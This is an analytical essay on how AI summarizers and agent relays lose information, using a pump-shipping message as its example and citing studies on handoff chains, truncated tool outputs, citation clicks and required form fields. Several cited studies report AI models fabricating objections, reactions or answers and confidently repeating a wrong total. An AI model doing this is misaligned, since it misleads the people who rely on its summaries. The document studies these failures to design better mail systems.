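The 46-word pump message takes about 12 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, a normal speed for adults. Its 21-word summary saves the manager about 6 seconds but drops the ban on shipping. Long threads account for most of the time that summaries can save, so a mail system could leave short messages unsummarized and lose little of that saving.

A sender can remove the AI writer from the chain by sending the original notes. If the pump engineer sends the three bullets, there is no AI writer to add "testing went well overall" to the message. *Posting some prompts*, a LessWrong post, quotes Byrne Hobart's request to people who publish AI-generated text, "please just share the prompt." Readers can then have their own AI write the version they need. The post reports no known examples of anyone doing this.

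Sending plain notes may also be better for the sender's reputation. In *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, Tangermann (2026) reports that the head of a recruiting company banned AI-written internal messages. The article also describes experiments in which supervisors trusted an employee's report 68% of the time if the employee had not used AI and 24% of the time if the employee had. The gap reflects only how the supervisors see AI use, because they were not judging the quality of the work.

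Some relays are worth keeping. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends using a separate agent as a filter when a subtask produces more than 1,000 tokens, most of them are irrelevant, and there are clear criteria for what to extract. A customer's full order history fits that description, but the pump message doesn't, because it is far shorter and nearly all of it matters. A relay may also be there to remove private details, which would be exposed if the relay were taken out.

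### Summarize from the source

The assistant that compiles the weekly report could work from the engineer's email instead of the thread summary. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu (2026) measured the effect of this kind of change, using 56 small text-based puzzles with hidden rules. In the basic chain, eight agents each play one round. Each writes a note of at most 300 characters for the next agent, based on the note it received and its own round. The puzzles' designer could state all the rules within that limit.

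Here are the average scores of OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol in rounds 5 to 8, out of 5, on the ten puzzles where it lost most:

| What the next player receives | What the note's writer can read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The records of all rounds so far | 3.47 |
| The records of all earlier rounds | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own full history, as the same agent plays every round | No note | 4.24 |

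The total loss is 4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59 points. Changing the player accounts for none of this, since the third and fourth scores are almost equal. Compressing the records once loses 4.29 − 3.47 = 0.82 points. Compressing them again loses another 3.47 − 1.65 = 1.82 points, or 70% of the total. The second compression's share was 82% for the stronger gpt-6-astra but only 40% for gpt-5.6-terra, which lost about as much from the first compression as from the second.

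Across all 56 puzzles, letting gpt-6.1-sol write from the records regained 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or 61%. This is probably a safer estimate than the one from the ten worst puzzles, because choosing the worst also favors puzzles where the basic chain did badly by chance.

Liu's explanation is that notes contain conclusions, while some observations make sense only next to later ones. On puzzles that the model solved within two rounds, the loss was just 0.03 points. An explicit ban on shipping doesn't have to be inferred, so this experiment provides little evidence about how often a chain would drop one. The experiment is more relevant to patterns. If three weekly summaries each leave out two leaking seals as a minor detail, a quarterly report based on them can't show that the leaks keep happening.

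Keeping the source also makes it possible to correct a mistake. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of a note that records a wrong total of $55 but not the items behind it. If someone later points out which item was wrong, a model with only that note can't recalculate. Four of the eight models tested then confidently repeated the wrong total, although they declined to answer when they had no note. The models could make the correction when a note of the same length kept the items and dropped the total. So if a summary has room for only one line, "2 of 40 seals leaked, retest on the 10th" is better than "on track for 14 March".

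If later systems can't access the source, they can at least avoid rewriting old summaries. *ConCise* (2026) adds each new note to the earlier ones and leaves those unchanged. The file keeps growing, though, and this method doesn't recover anything the first note omitted.

### Check that the source arrives

A summarizer can't use text that the surrounding software never passes to it. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, looked for such losses in an agent that diagnoses computer faults from system records. They divided the agent's work into five boundaries:

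| Boundary | What they found |
|---|---|
| From a tool's output to the model | The software cut 34% of results |
| From receiving a result to acting on it | 51% of 554 workers stopped at exactly their step limit |
| From one turn to later turns | In one comparison, keeping more history raised use from 303,000 to 545,000 tokens |
| From a worker to the final verdict | 98 of the 554 workers passed on nothing |
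| From one run to the next | Nothing carried over, by design |

The software cut every long result at a fixed length, so whatever came last was lost, even though the largest prompt used only 5.75% of the model's capacity. In the cut results, an early field reached the model 99.3% of the time and a late one only 4.7%. The agent correctly diagnosed 40 to 55 of 60 faults when the evidence was in the early field, and 0 to 24 when it was in the late one.

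A controlled test did not confirm the apparent causal link between the cut and the errors. With the cut switched back on, the agent found the culprit in all 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without it. The cut raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68 because the agent had to find the answer another way, which a manager who reads only a summary usually can't do. On a larger record, where the culprit was harder to spot, the agent succeeded in 3 of 6 runs without the cut and 0 of 5 with it, but these are too few runs to settle the question.

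Sehgal and colleagues locate losses by comparing what each step produced with what the next step received. An ordinary log contains only what the next step received, so it can't be used to identify what went missing. For email, a tester could put a made-up condition in the last line of a long thread and look for it in the text that reaches the summarizer. If the condition isn't there, changing the summarizer's prompt won't recover it. This method requires storing a second copy of people's mail, which needs the same protection as the first.

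### Link claims to the source

Links let a reader check a summary without searching for the original passage. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a tool in which clicking a summary sentence opens the patient's note at the matching sentence. The 46 clinicians who tried it gave it 86 out of 100 for usability, but the study did not measure how many errors they caught. The tool labels a match "verified" if its embedding similarity is at least 0.70. Frias's pair of opposite drug instructions scored 0.96, so a "verified" sentence may still contradict its source.

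Most evidence suggests that readers seldom open sources:

- Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% on pages without a summary.
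- Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even with that task, click rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%.
- Clinicians in the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they checked 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less completely.

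The clinicians' figure is much higher, perhaps because they are responsible for the record, but it is also self-reported. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) tested 30 people and found that AI summaries made no significant difference to how many results they opened. None of these studies covers office email, where someone who passes on a wrong date can be blamed for it.

Checking also takes time. A participant in *Attribution Gradients* (2025) spent 47 seconds on one pass through an AI answer, its source and a follow-up question. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) also points out that ordinary citations don't show which statements are most likely to be wrong.

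A more basic problem is that a link has to be attached to a sentence in the summary. The first pump summary doesn't mention Priya, so the reader has no link to her objection. *ReadingMachine* (2026), a system for summarizing large collections of text, lists the points in the source that a summary leaves out. A mail program could do the same and show "4 points not in this summary" under the text. The list would include many trivial points, because the check for missing points has to be strict to be useful.

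### Fields for the pump message

Suppose the company replaces the summary of the pump message with four required fields. A careful person might fill them in like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to ship on 3 March, the date now set |
| Uncertainty | One test failed. It may be a sensor fault, but the sender doubts it. |
| Objections | Priya and the sender |
| Conditions | Do not ship until the hot test is repeated. Omar can approve an exception. |

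Six of the eight elements are now present, so retention is 75%, up from 38% for the first summary. Weighted retention is 14 out of 16, or 88%, up from 31%. This is a best case, because the person who filled in the form knew which elements counted.

The form is also about as long as the message, which contains all eight elements. The manager should just read the message. The fields are more useful later in the chain, on a route like this:

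1. The engineer writes the message and confirms the four fields, which an AI system may have filled in.
2. The manager reads the message without a summary.
3. The assistant writes the weekly report from the message. Ordinary software copies the objections and conditions into it word for word and adds a link.

The director's line then reads "Pump order: set for 3 March", with the ban on shipping directly below it. If an AI agent will act on the report, the conditions field should also name a fallback, which is one of the four parts that Sun and colleagues restored to damaged handoffs.

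The two missing elements, the 11 passed tests and the temperature of 80 °C, have no field of their own. Fields also separate a claim from its reason. Priya and the sender may object because they doubt the sensor explanation, but the form doesn't connect the objection to the doubt. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a similar complaint about an AI-generated hospital summary, which listed a patient's medicines but not why doctors had chosen them. A field's label can also make a statement sound stronger than it was, as when "I'd rather wait a week", a preference, is listed under "Objections".

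A form with every field filled in can still contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models that followed the required format more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the values wrong.

### When a field has nothing to hold

Most messages contain no objection, so a compulsory objection field can lead the model to invent one. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested a similar case by asking 13 models how people had reacted to a social media post, showing them the number of likes and replies but not the replies themselves. GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 2% of cases when it answered in prose, and in all 40 cases when it had to fill in required fields. When each field also allowed a non-answer such as "insufficient evidence", GPT-5.5 never made up a reaction, but all nine open-weight models still did, in 60% to 100% of cases.

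An objection field should also take free text, not a choice between "low", "medium" and "high" concern. For support calls without a transcript, GPT-5.5 chose a customer mood from a fixed list every time, but it never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the quotation field.

Even if the model rarely invented objections, the false ones would far outnumber the real ones. If 50 of 10,000 messages contain an objection and the model invents an objection in 2% of the others, the company gets 199 false objections and at most 50 real ones.

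The field can also fail in the opposite way, by reading "None" almost every time. If only one message in 200 carries an objection, readers will soon stop looking at the field, and people who fill it in by hand may type "None" out of habit. "None" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that nobody objected when asked or that nobody was asked. The silence of the 98 workers who passed on nothing was ambiguous too, and it looked like a finding that nothing was wrong. The form should distinguish the two meanings, and the company should require the field only for messages that call for a decision.

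### Letting the reader ask questions

A form works only if its designer knows what readers will need. LAAC (short for "LLM as a Communicator") lets readers ask questions instead. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu, 2025) describes LAAC's three AI agents. One interviews the sender, another turns the interview into structured notes, and a third answers the reader's questions from those notes.

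The test used five published computer science papers, with experts playing the authors. The notes were 85% to 90% accurate for abstracts and main contributions, but only 60% to 70% for detailed methods and statistics, where "94.3% accuracy" could become "high accuracy". When the second agent processed the same interview ten times, one limitation the author had mentioned appeared in only seven of the ten sets of notes.

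In a test with 50 questions, the third agent answered accurately 82% of the time when the notes contained the answer. When they didn't, it made up an answer 31% of the time. So if Priya's objection is missing from the notes, a manager who asks "Who objected, and why?" may get a confidently stated answer that is made up.

These tests are small and preliminary, and the models are old. The agent that answers questions also sees only the notes, a weakness that better models won't remove. Giving it the interview as well would apply the lesson of the puzzle experiment. Rafi and colleagues recommend that senders confirm the notes before anyone reads them and that each note link to the statement behind it. The interview would take senders' time, and they might say things in it that not every reader should be able to ask about.

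### Prompts come last

Prompts help in some cases. Earlier experiments found gains from asking models to keep uncertain statements uncertain, combining stricter translation instructions with a low temperature, and having a model reason more before it judges a position. Asking models to preserve tone worked for one model and only partly for another.

But a prompt can't make up for a missing source. On the ten puzzles where gpt-6.1-sol lost most, telling it to revise the inherited note raised its score from 1.65 to 1.98, while telling it to keep a ledger of confirmed, excluded and open points lowered the score to 1.57. Giving it access to the records raised the score to 3.47, and allowing a note of 1,500 characters instead of 300 raised it to 3.83. Where nobody can keep the records, a longer note is therefore the next thing to try.

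The output format can also override a prompt. When Usman's models answered in prose, an instruction not to guess people's reactions cut invented reactions from 39% to 4%. When the models had to fill in required fields, the same instruction had no effect on four of the six tested. A company should choose the format first and then test the prompt with it.

### When to write or read unaided

People should write a message themselves when its strength or the effort behind it is part of what they want to convey, as in a serious objection. For a binding condition, they need only write that one sentence themselves and make sure the AI writer doesn't change it.

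Readers should read the source before doing something hard to undo, such as shipping an order or promising a date. But a summary saves little time if they have to check all of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians changed only about 8% of the text in AI-drafted reports, but reviewing them took as long as before because every statement still needed checking.

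Nobody can read every long thread this way, but the decisive message is often short. A director who is about to promise a customer 14 March could read the engineer's three bullets in about 10 seconds.
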